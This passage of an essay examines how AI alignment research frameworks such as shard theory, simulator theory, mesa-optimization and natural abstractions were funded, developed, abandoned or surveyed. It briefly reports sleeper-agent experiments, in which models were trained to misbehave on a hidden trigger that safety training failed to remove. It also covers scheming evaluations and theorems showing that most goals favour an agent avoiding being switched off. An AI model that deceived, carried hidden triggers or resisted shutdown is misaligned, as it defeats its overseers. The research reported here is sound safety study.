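However, a small field can also bring people together, because the same few researchers keep meeting and some of them work on more than one theory. The natural abstractions entry lists a paper on factored space models, which concern causes at different levels of abstraction. Its authors include Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, and Leon Lang, who had reviewed Wentworth's work. Another author, Sam Eisenstat, has also published his own theory of concepts, called condensation.

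At least one of the groups is tiny. Nobody seems to have measured whether groups compare their theories more as they grow, and the people they hire give some reason to doubt that they would.

### Who gets hired

The training programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS) interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other prominent people in AI safety in the winter and spring of 2024. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd et al., 2024), divides researchers into three types. Connectors develop original theories and link them to experiments, Iterators run many experiments quickly, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Hubinger and Turner are two of the four people it names as Connectors.

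According to the EA Forum copy of the report, most small labs exist to pursue the vision of the Connector who founded them. Such a lab has little use for a second Connector. It wants Iterators, who will help develop the founder's framework but won't necessarily question it. Larger organizations also mostly wanted Iterators or Amplifiers, though many would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. One interviewee said there were plenty of idea people, but many of them didn't have very good ideas.

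People who funded independent researchers had similar preferences. They thought there were enough talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. By 2024, a newcomer had a better chance of being paid to work on somebody else's agenda than on a new one. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the funding explanation, in which researchers invent frameworks to get paid.

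The interviews took place at least a year after the last of the five frameworks appeared, so they don't show what funders wanted when the founders started. They also suggest that funding was easier to get for a founder whose framework was already established. The report gives the agendas of MATS mentors as an example of the existing research directions that funders liked, and Wentworth had been a MATS mentor.

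In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) offered to mentor people who would choose a project from her list. Vinayak Pathak, apparently the same Pathak who later wrote the 2026 paper on robust bandits with her, asked in the comments to see the list before deciding whether to apply. This is a sensible way to make progress on hard mathematics, but newcomers learn one framework thoroughly from its founder without having to learn another.

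Funding for existing agendas can keep frameworks apart as effectively as funding for new ones. An Iterator is paid to advance the employer's theory, and a Connector builds a reputation on original ideas. Someone who spent a year working out where shard theory and mesa-optimization differ in their predictions would fit neither description well.

John Teichman carried out 23 more interviews for MATS in late 2025. His update on the EA Forum reports that organizations still preferred Iterators for technical research. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over the routine running of experiments. Organizations also lacked senior people to supervise beginners, so they relied heavily on past work with a candidate or endorsements from trusted colleagues. This reliance could discourage newcomers from criticizing a mentor's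 framework, though the update doesn't report anyone saying so.

Both reports summarize impressions from anonymous interviews with people MATS chose. A critic of the 2024 report argued that if MATS doubted the field's direction, it should use its influence to promote the research it considered most important instead of training the people employers wanted.

### Schools and coined terms

Researchers also want recognition, which doesn't always come with funding. Adam Shimi, who wrote the early introduction to infra-Bayesianism, has said that when he opens a new post on the Alignment Forum, he wonders how it relates to the rest of the field. He usually guesses from the author's name and a few keywords, which place the post in a school such as Paul Christiano's or MIRI's.

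He contrasts this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, where readers hardly need to know who wrote a paper. Most papers in that field prove one of a few kinds of result, such as a faster algorithm or a limit that no algorithm can beat, and anyone trained in the field can see how the result fits in.

If readers sort work by school, researchers benefit from having a school of their own. A complexity theorist who improves someone else's bound gets credit for the better bound, but when an alignment researcher repairs a flaw in shard theory, readers may associate the repair with Turner. Coined terms strengthen this effect, because every use of "simulacrum" reminds people of janus. Having coined a term may also make a researcher reluctant to admit that it overlaps with another, as "shard" and "mesa-objective" can, because giving up the word wouldn't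 provide a new idea in return.

The 2024 interviews offer some support for this. Kidd and colleagues report that presenting a complete model of how advanced AI could lead to disaster seems to carry high status, although it is very hard to make such a model predict anything accurately. They also found that many more aspiring Connectors applied to training programmes than organizations wanted to hire. Status could explain why people keep preparing for a job that few employers offer, but so could a sincere belief that the field needs better theories.

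Even the report's classification of researchers fits the pattern. Kidd and colleagues acknowledged that Rohin Shah, Wentworth, Kosoy and Shimi, among others, had already proposed classifications, but thought theirs was different enough to be worth adding. Wentworth's types were theorist, experimentalist and distillator, and Kosoy's were proser and poet.

But inventing a term is an unreliable way to get credit. OpenAI's paper on the toxic persona didn't cite "Simulators", and Langosco and colleagues tested Hubinger's ideas under a different name, goal misgeneralization.

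Apparently nobody has checked whether researchers who coin terms receive more citations, grants or job offers than others with equally good ideas, so the credit explanation rests mostly on its plausibility and a few interview remarks.

### An incubator for new agendas

One programme, Refine, was funded specifically to produce new frameworks. Shimi ran it at Conjecture from August to October 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. He explained his reasons that July in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach offered a full solution to alignment, and that many important discoveries in the history of science had come from evidence revealed by different approaches rather than from one genius who saw through the irrelevant details.

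Shimi thought existing programmes made such variety less likely. Newcomers learned the field from an established researcher and absorbed that person's assumptions about what the problem was, which made it hard to explore a very different approach later. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started alone struggled to get any feedback.

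Refine borrowed its model from startup incubators. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment, then ten weeks proposing, discussing and writing up ideas. They looked at each idea's assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed, then either developed it further or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi mentored everyone himself because he wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could see value in almost any approach.

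The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Hubinger, Wentworth and Kosoy, the founders of three existing frameworks, agreed to judge the work of at least a few participants, as did Steven Byrnes and Ramana Kumar.

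Shimi assessed the program that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Refine had aimed to create researchers like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, who each had a radically different agenda of their own. By that measure, he scored the result 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

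The participants gained a good deal in other ways. They posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. The posts drew modest attention. On the forum's *Refine* page, a post by Bricman on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios has 17 points, compared with 51 for Shimi's account of how the programme went.

Shimi blamed the way he had recruited and taught. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have begun with a broad survey of existing work and with exercises in finding holes in theories of alignment. He had once worried that newcomers would absorb too many of their elders' assumptions, but he came to think that people needed more contact with existing theories to produce useful new ones.

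He also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves the hardest questions to the next generation and he thought he had a promising way to work on them himself. He planned no second cohort, partly because SERI MATS was already training many people.

A three-month cohort of five people is too small to show that the method can't work. Even if each participant had a one-in-three chance of founding a new framework, all five would fail about 13% of the time. Still, the result suggests that wanting originality and paying for it are not enough to create a framework.

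Refine can't have created any of the five frameworks in this comparison. Three were at least two years old when it began, and the central essays of the other two came out about a month after it began. Conjecture's outlook may have mattered more than the programme. Shimi wrote that Refine suited Conjecture's mission of finding many angles of attack on alignment, and janus was working at Conjecture when "Simulators" appeared. A company with that mission had a reason to welcome a new theory, but there is no known evidence that it discouraged janus from engaging with existing ones.

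### Wentworth's streetlight

Wentworth has argued that the field's incentives lead researchers away from difficult theories. In December 2024, *The Field of AI Alignment* retold the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks that most safety researchers similarly work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

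He explains this mainly by selection, using two invented newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, even when its sensors might mislead people. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is making progress on something, even though nobody can easily measure whether it helps humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, even if nobody intended it.

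Companies could have a similar effect if a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly consults several safety researchers and adopts the theory of whichever one objects least. Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which another newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start on it, and turns back to something easier before she notices.

He blames the recruitment of ordinary science students through effective altruism clubs. He would prefer people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they can borrow tools from other subjects. He also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so they encourage one another to work on the hard problems.

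His argument could explain why each framework remains so small, since people who make no visible progress on a hard theory leave it or lose their funding. It doesn't explain why the theorists have several frameworks. If anything, selection for easy problems should draw everyone toward the same few tractable topics, and he says this has happened to some extent.

The MATS interviews support part of this. Kidd and colleagues judge Iterators partly by how many papers or code contributions they produce in a given time. They say training Connectors takes a long time and yields little along the way. Visible output therefore does seem to be rewarded, but this doesn't show that the rewarded work is useless, which Wentworth explicitly assumed rather than argued for.

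Many replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* challenged this starting point. One critic pointed out that no theorem rules out debate, so Wentworth was far too confident that Bob had achieved nothing. Leo Gao compared him to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching while the networks kept improving. Researchers had also ignored some of the most important papers on larger models when they came out, so a field can be a poor judge of which work is on the right path.

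Wentworth answered that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work also spread the most. He conceded that interpretability seemed to have a healthier culture, and thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five Refine participants, had helped to organize ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth praised. He replied with a parody in which a researcher called John chooses provocative dismissal over careful engagement because dismissal doesn't require him to understand other people's research. The parody applies Wentworth's selection argument to criticism of rival theories, and it works as an explanation of why so little of that criticism is thorough.

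Another commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, thought the essay left out MIRI's role. In the commenter's view, MIRI had promoted the mathematical study of agents and then more or less declared defeat, which led many people to think all such work was hopeless. The commenter also said MIRI had paid too little attention to earlier research, partly out of hubris.

Later reviewers of the essay were still divided. One gave it −4 points, said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, and thought much of what he called looking under the streetlight was a reasonable choice of tractable problems. Another gave it +4 and found the account of people flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem. Nobody in the exchange gave figures on how many newcomers start on hard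 problems and then leave them, although training programmes could collect these from their former participants.

### The case for specializing

The separation may also be a reasonable division of labor. Nobody knows which theory of alignment will be useful, and Shimi has argued that it would be premature for the whole field to adopt one set of assumptions. Suppose five frameworks each have an independent 10% chance of leading to a solution. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Putting everyone on one framework would be better only if the extra people raised its chance from 10% to more than 41%.

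This result depends heavily on the frameworks being independent. Suppose all five rely on a shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being false. If it is true, each framework has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each one still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 34%. Researchers are more likely to notice a shared assumption if they read one another's work, so a good portfolio of theories still needs some people to compare them.

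Studying a rival framework may also take a smaller share of a researcher's time than it seems. If it takes a month, a researcher who expects to work on a theory for five years would spend one month in 60 on it. That is worthwhile if it makes the other 59 months more than about 1.7% more productive. A one-in-ten chance of finding an idea that improves the work by a fifth would be enough. Someone who expects to have only two years before AI becomes very capable would need an average gain of more than 4%, and might reasonably refuse. Writing and publishing a full review takes longer and mainly benefits other people, so it is harder to justify this way.

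Commenters on Wentworth's essay discussed whether original thinkers need to work alone. One pointed out that Einstein and Darwin went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another replied that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though the commenter didn't know how many were about science. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 repeatedly said that Connectors need more than study and experiments. Good Connectors tend to argue regularly with a wide circle of people, and they need to because they are more likely than Iterators to become attached to their first ideas.

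Specialization is a good explanation for why researchers working on Kosoy's theorems and on shard theory rarely engage with one another, because a result in one has little bearing on the other. It is a weaker explanation for shard theory and mesa-optimization, since both theories describe the same trained networks. Turner and Hubinger already understand each other's theories well enough to write a dialogue about them, so the effort of learning a rival framework can't be what keeps them from agreeing on an experiment.

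## How do alignment frameworks end?

Turner developed shard theory for less than a year, from February to December 2022, according to the research page of his website. He was working on something else by the time anyone could have arranged an experiment to test his views against Hubinger's. Founders of other frameworks also moved on, or other people took up their ideas under new names. This could help explain why rival frameworks rarely engage with one another, since a dispute is hard to settle when one side has stopped working on it.

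### Shard theory after 2022

*Shard Theory*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, shows that the work shifted abruptly from theory to experiments. Nearly all of Turner's theoretical posts in it date from July to December 2022. From March 2023, his team's posts mostly report experiments on mazes, language models and training methods. Readers preferred the experimental posts, giving 441 points to one on steering the language model GPT-2-XL and 261 to the central essay on the theory.

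In October 2024, Turner gave three reasons for the switch. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He "got emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong". Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to bring up shard theory when they asked how he did it.

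Turner then came up with the cheese vector for the maze, and his team steered GPT-2-XL the same way, using the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The method changes the sentiment of the text without further training. But at Google DeepMind, where Turner was a research scientist by November 2023, he and Mark Kurzeja tried to steer the Gemini model toward higher benchmark scores and failed.

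Critch's advice partly worked. Dozens of papers built on the technique, but few seem to examine shards. It's also unclear how much shard theory contributed to the technique. A member of the maze team said they wouldn't have tried the project without the theory, but hadn't yet worked out how much credit it deserved.

Gradient routing, which Turner supervised in 2024, is closer to shard theory's original question of which influences a training signal will strengthen. In ordinary training, an example can change any parameter in the network. Gradient routing lets engineers decide part of the outcome in advance by choosing which parameters each kind of data may change, so that knowledge of virology, for instance, ends up in one region that they can later switch off. Consistency training, Turner's main project until September 2025, has less to do with shards. It trains a model to respond as it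 would have without an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that experts usually pick answer B.

In 2024 Turner called shard theory "broadly correct", but said that he and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain its first intuitions and never got far into the interesting parts. He wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory and had set out his claims as separate propositions, which are easier to criticize. He still hoped to supervise work on a formal version. He also found it harder to say what shards a chatbot would have than to identify those of a person or a maze-solving network.

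Other people had already written out the theory's propositions. LawrenceC published nine theses in December 2022, and Leon Lang divided the theory into "atomic claims" the following month. So just as Turner was leaving, critics got a version they could test.

Pope moved on around the same time. By the end of 2023 he was working on ways to track how a language model's behavior drifts as it helps train itself, according to Gavin, who compiled that year's survey of alignment agendas. The agenda for this work had appeared in April, two months before AXRP introduced Pope as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory. He doesn't seem to have published a retrospective like Turner's.

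Turner left the theory three and a half years before his unrelated departure from Google DeepMind in June 2026, though his group of trainees at MATS had kept the name "Team Shard". His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* (2026), he resigned because the contract didn't restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance strongly enough, and he was unemployed that July.

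### Simulator theory after Conjecture

Conjecture published janus's essay in September 2022 and turned to a different plan, cognitive emulation, the next year. The plan was to build only AI systems that partly emulate human reasoning, on the theory that human-like heuristics would make a system less likely to do anything extreme. Such a system would be a limited tool that helps people deal with more dangerous AI, and its existence would make it politically easier to ban AI without such limits. Conjecture could adopt this plan without deciding that janus was wrong, because one can believe that language models are simulators and still prefer to build something whose reasoning is easier to follow.

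janus wrote another post about simulacra in January 2023. Later that year, Gavin listed janus and Kees Dupuis under cyborgism, an agenda for speeding up alignment research by having people work closely with language models. The person stays involved throughout and doesn't hand the research to an autonomous agent. Cyborgism is easy to connect to simulator theory, since someone who thinks a model can produce many characters has a reason to learn how to call up the useful ones. But cyborgism is a way of working, and people can practice it without resolving Habryka's objections to the theory.

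Research on personas later took over janus's central distinction, not always with credit, so one can't trace the theory's influence through citations alone.

### Mesa-optimization without the search

The terms from the 2019 paper spread further than its definition of an optimizer. In Gavin's survey, one line of interpretability research aims to solve inner alignment by reading a model's internal objectives. Another entry describes researchers who deliberately produce misaligned models to test their theories. Hubinger led work of this kind at Anthropic. In January 2024, his team reported training language models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior.

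That experiment tested whether existing deception would survive training. Because the researchers had put the deception there, the experiment couldn't test the 2019 argument that training might produce deception unaided, and its significance didn't depend on finding a search process inside the network. By 2025, many researchers were testing models for "scheming", which is similar to deceptive alignment except that a schemer doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer.

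Dropping the search requirement also made testing easier, since evaluators didn't have to examine a network's internals. The claim about search has survived mainly in studies of small game-playing networks and in the natural abstractions agenda.

The Shallow Review's entry on the natural abstractions agenda says that researchers hope to find the part of an AI that works like a utility function and replace it with the user's values, expressed in the AI's own concepts, which it calls retargeting the search. The plan works only if Wentworth is right about concepts and networks have a replaceable objective, as a mesa-optimizer does. If a capable network is made of shards, engineers might find the concept of the user's values but have no single place to put it. The dispute between Hubinger and Turner therefore matters to supporters of natural abstractions, even though Wentworth's theorems don't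 depend on who is right.

### Two founders who stayed

Wentworth was still leading the work on natural abstractions in 2025. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject runs from his toy model of a medical sensor in December 2019 to his paper with Lorell in September 2025. In May 2023, two months after the long reviews of his work, he proposed the Lightcone Theorem as a possible better foundation for the theory. He and Lorell then developed natural latents. They kept the hypothesis but replaced much of the mathematics that the reviewers had criticized.

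The index also includes a negative result, a June 2024 post titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures". A mixture here combines one probability distribution with a small amount of another. This matters for translation between Alice and Bob because their predictions would never match exactly in practice. The 2025 theorem assumes that their predictions agree, so it doesn't remove the difficulty.

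A few others have joined the work. The Shallow Review's entry lists Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell, but no funder. The same LessWrong index includes Thane Ruthenis's four-part series from September 2025 on building standalone models of the world.

Kosoy also still leads her own agenda and published new theorems with Appel in 2025 and with Pathak in 2026. Other people can now use the framework too. Aryal and colleagues have built a working agent with it, and Gelb has written an introduction to it. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI in 2021, but her work continued after MIRI largely gave up on theory of this kind.

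### MIRI closes its theory team

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would be, including how it should reason about a world that contains it. MIRI made this its focus in 2013, after about six years spent mainly trying to build communities concerned with existential risk. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, according to its strategy update on the EA Forum. In 2024 it changed direction again.

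MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy would be the institute's top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In its June newsletter, MIRI said that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

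One of the departing researchers, abramdemski (2024), wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't secured funding. The decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. In December, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote on the EA Forum that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

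The reason MIRI gave was about time, and it didn't say the mathematics was wrong. Someone who expected advanced AI to take another fifty years could agree with MIRI about the theorems and still fund more of them. The research also continued. The Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions lists a later post by Demski about Eisenstat's theory of concepts, along with a paper by Garrabrant and others.

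A reader commenting on MIRI's June newsletter noted that MIRI had often reinvented itself, and that its founders originally wanted to bring about superhuman AI without worrying about whether it would be friendly. MIRI abandoned that aim because of an argument about danger. Institutions can therefore change course because they are persuaded they were wrong, though the 2024 change happened for other reasons.

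### Sorting the outcomes

| Line of work | Outcome by 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Founders left it for other work; other researchers absorbed some of its methods | Turner's three reasons; his posts after 2022; Pope's new agenda |
| Simulator theory | Absorbed, partly under the name "persona" | Persona researchers use its central distinction, with and without credit |
| Mesa-optimization | Absorbed, with deceptive alignment partly renamed "scheming" | Researchers test for deception without looking for a search |
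| Natural abstractions | Continuing, with revised mathematics | Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Continuing | Kosoy's theorems of 2025 and 2026 |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Dropped by the institution, continued by individuals | MIRI's newsletters; later work by Demski and Garrabrant |

None of the five frameworks counts as refuted. Only shard theory clearly fits the idea that frameworks fade when people leave, since janus's and Hubinger's ideas gained users after 2022 and two founders never left. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. A supporter of simulator theory could say it is continuing, and a strict reader of the 2019 paper could say researchers abandoned mesa-optimization when they stopped requiring it to involve a search.

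The two continuing frameworks are the most mathematical, which may help explain why they have continued. A theorem stays proved when the technology changes, and its author can go on to prove another. But both frameworks also have founders who made the theory their main work for years, and five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### The power-seeking theorems

For a theory that its author gave up because of an argument, the best candidate is Turner's work before shard theory. From autumn 2019 to June 2022, he tried to prove that most goals would give an agent reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. He defined the power available in a situation s as

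POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V*_R is the highest total reward that an agent starting from s can expect under R. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) from the total because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

Suppose the agent can move from s to any of n end states, where it stays forever, and each end state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The formula then reduces to the average of the highest of n random numbers, which is n / (n + 1). Power is 0.5 with one end state and 0.75 with three.

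Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Only its long-run average reward counts. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions. Turner proved general results of this kind in a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2021.

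The result describes agents that follow the best possible policy for their reward function. If training on a reward doesn't generally produce a network that maximizes it, as Turner came to argue in 2022, then the three-quarters figure isn't an estimate of how many trained networks would resist being switched off. In his October 2024 reflections, Turner wrote that his papers treat reward as the agent's goal without stating that assumption. He sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people about what reinforcement learning will produce, though he was still proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis.

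This is a qualified counterexample to the idea that frameworks never end because of arguments. The theorems are still valid, and Turner gave up only the claim that they are relevant to trained networks. The argument also came out of his own conversations with Pope, so no rival had to persuade him. He still worried about power, and in November 2024 he published an essay about AIs that might seek it for its own sake.

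Turner's earlier project, attainable utility preservation, ended differently. It worked in experiments and nobody disproved it, but the problem it was meant to solve came to seem unlikely. Turner introduced the method in 2018. It penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. It was meant to stop a cleaning robot from smashing vases in its hurry, without anyone having to list everything it shouldn't break. Turner had expected general AI to come from robotics and simulated games. By 2024 he thought that a robot controlled by a language model might break a vase through clumsiness, but was unlikely to take the request so literally.

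### Why a whole framework is hard to refute

Shard theory's nine theses show why a result can defeat part of a framework and leave the rest intact. The forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists them to ask how the theory has held up. One thesis is that the reward function is a poor guide to what an agent optimizes. Another is that engineers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when they give rewards. A model trained only on honest solutions still learned to cheat, which fitted the first of these theses and counted against the claim of reliability in the second.

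Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments count slightly against a third thesis, path dependence. The thesis that goal misgeneralization isn't a problem for alignment is harder to test, because it depends on how much harm an AI with partly wrong values would do, which we can't learn from a mouse in a maze.

If the nine theses were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all nine being true would be only 13%, but on average about seven would be true. Turner could therefore call the theory "broadly correct" while a critic listed two theses that had failed, and both could be right. Critics could have refuted the framework only if its supporters had said beforehand which theses were essential to it.

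In 2022, *Shard Theory: An Overview* acknowledged that the theory contradicted some known facts about humans, and said that these failures "might well falsify the theory". Turner's 2024 assessment doesn't return to them, and nobody seems to have announced whether they did falsify it.

Narrowing a claim also makes it easier to defend. Turner limited *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods, and one critic complained that this leaves out systems such as AlphaZero, which plan ahead, and treats the most important cases as annoying exceptions. The narrower claim offers less reassurance about agents that plan.

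One commenter on the question about chain-of-thought agents thought shard theory describes current language models fairly well but is dangerously incomplete as a guide to future ones, which might become more coherent as they reflect. Turner's critics had made much the same objection in 2022. The theory's founders had largely stopped writing about it before either side could develop the argument.

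### What nobody writes down

When Gavin surveyed the field in 2023, he said there was no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". He also found that the active research agendas had changed completely in the five years since he joined the field. Newcomers will therefore regularly come across a promising theory that nobody has posted about for two years, and will have to guess why.

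A founder's silence is poor evidence that a theory is mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of founders of mistaken theories stop work within three years, and that 60% of founders of sound ones do too, because of new jobs, tiredness or lack of money. A newcomer who started with even odds should then raise the chance that the theory is mistaken only from 50% to 57%. The newcomer would learn far more from a note in which the founder explained that a proof had failed or a grant had run out.

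Without such notes, people may repeat work that already failed, or avoid a theory that was dropped only because its founder got tired. They may also mistake a departure for an admission that the theory was wrong. Turner and MIRI both stopped pursuing lines of theory without declaring them false, so the record doesn't support opponents who count either case as a victory.

Renaming a framework causes a different loss, because people who know only the new name tend to miss objections made under the old one. Habryka's criticism of simulator theory appears below janus's essay, and someone who learns about personas from a laboratory's paper has no reason to look there, although his doubts about the mechanism also apply to explanations based on characters. A researcher who first encounters the idea of scheming in an evaluation may never see the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expected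 it in 2019, or their doubts about when training would meet those conditions.

Keeping a good record of how a framework changed or ended doesn't take much work. Wentworth published updates to his overall research plan in December 2022 and December 2023, so readers can follow how his approach changed. Turner explained why he left shard theory in a few paragraphs. But he wrote them nearly two years after he left and posted them on his own website, so people who find the 2022 shard theory posts on LessWrong may never see them.

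## Do newsletters, literature reviews and agenda surveys connect the frameworks?

A newcomer who can't tell whether a theory has failed or people have just stopped discussing it could consult a survey of the field. A survey can list who works on what, restate the claims of two theories in common terms, or assess which claims have held up. The surveys that cover these frameworks list a lot of work, but they only occasionally restate claims in common terms and do little to assess them.

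### From a newsletter to a database

Rohin Shah, who defended a modest version of simulator theory, also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized new papers and posts. An author known as Larks reviewed the field's literature every year, largely to help donors decide where to give. Those reviews had ended by the time Gavin compiled the first Shallow Review in 2023. He instead wanted to let people find out what had become of an exciting idea they heard about at a conference, or who else was working on it.

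Gavin complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that nothing stopped it from losing what it had learned. He ended his introduction with "See you in 5 years", but second and third editions followed in 2024 and 2025. The number of links grew from about 200 to 300 and then 800, partly because the reviewers looked harder and partly because there was more to find.

The third edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It is a project of the research group Arb, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving funded it. One of the reviewers told a reader that they were thinking of updating it in real time instead of once a year.

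### Ten minutes a link

The reviewers' software collected more than 3,000 links from arXiv, forums, conferences and other people's lists. A language model filtered the links and assigned them to research agendas, but it missed things systematically, so people rechecked its selection by hand. According to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, the team also asked a language model to redraw the categories to fit the papers. The results "weren't very good", and the reviewers kept a tree of categories they had drawn up themselves.

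The team divided about 70 agendas among its members and spent about two hours on each. The 800 links average about 11 per agenda, which leaves about ten minutes per link if none of the time goes to writing. Ten minutes is enough to find out what a paper is about, but not to check a proof or work out whether two authors mean the same thing by "abstraction".

Comparing every agenda with every other would be far more work. Seventy agendas make 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs, and at two hours a pair the comparisons would take 4,830 hours, or almost two and a half years of full-time work. This explains why a survey can't compare everything in the field. But the five frameworks make only ten pairs, and equally shallow comparisons of those would take 20 hours.

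Ten friends of the reviewers read a draft of about 80 pages, and the reviewers then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. The reviewers thank Turner, Wentworth and Kosoy, among others, for comments. Asking Wentworth about natural abstractions is a good way to get that entry right, but it gives him no reason to read the entry on Kosoy's work.

### Neighboring entries

Wentworth's and Kosoy's agendas are next to each other in the tree, under "ontology identification", the problem of finding out which concepts an AI uses and how they correspond to human ones. The reviewers also guessed which problems from a list by the researcher known as Davidad each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They chose three problems for each of these two agendas, including one that both share, which is that people could not take part as equals if superintelligent AIs bargained with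 each other over values.

This is useful because few readers would guess from a theorem about coin flips and one about slot machines that their authors were working on the same problem. But the entries don't explain how the two approaches differ. The natural abstractions entry refers readers to several related subjects, including causal abstractions and the Platonic representation hypothesis, but not to Kosoy's agenda. Her entry has no cross-references. Kosoy had already sketched a connection between the theories in her comment on the review by Erik and colleagues, but a reader with two hours could easily miss it.

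The survey's forum and website copies also differ. The natural abstractions entry on the forum lists four critiques, including Soares's notes and what is apparently the review by Erik and colleagues, listed under Chan's name, but the space for critiques on the website is empty. Someone who used only the website might conclude that nobody had criticized the theory, although it is one of the most thoroughly criticized of the five.

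The other three frameworks are harder to find because the reviewers changed their categories. They describe the agendas in the 2025 edition as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so they sort work mainly by what it does and less by whose ideas inspired it. This helps a student who is choosing a method, but it spreads the evidence about a theory across several sections. Work on planning in Sokoban appears under interpretability, and one of the papers appears again under the safety of reinforcement learning. "Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity", a 2025 piece by Oliver Sourbut and Turner, is under corrigibility, the study of AIs that accept correction. Anyone who wanted to know whether networks become mesa-optimizers would need all of these, but would have to know already that they were relevant in order to collect them.

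### The borrowed assumptions

The survey comes closest to translation in a list of assumptions. In the website edition of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the list appears in the entry on steering, which covers changes to a model's output probabilities as well as to its activations. Among other things, someone who relies on steering is supposed to assume the following:

- There are no mesa-optimizers.
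- The model learns a "fundamentally humanish ontology", or roughly the concepts that people have.
- There are no simulated agents.
- Zero-shot deception is hard, so a model is unlikely to deceive people successfully at its first attempt.

The first and last items on this list come from Hubinger and colleagues' concerns, the second is close to what Wentworth hopes to establish, and the third uses janus's vocabulary. An engineer who had read none of them could learn from the list what each would want to ask about a steering experiment.

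However, several methods share the list, and it wasn't written specifically for steering. The website edition repeats it in the entry on inoculation prompting, while the forum copy includes it only once, above a whole family of methods that adjust a model by optimizing its output. Most of the list dates from 2023, when Gavin headed it "Imputed assumptions". He was inferring what people who used these methods would have to believe, rather than reporting what they had told him. By 2025 the word "imputed" was gone and the assumptions appeared under "theory of change", where a reader could take them for the researchers' own account.

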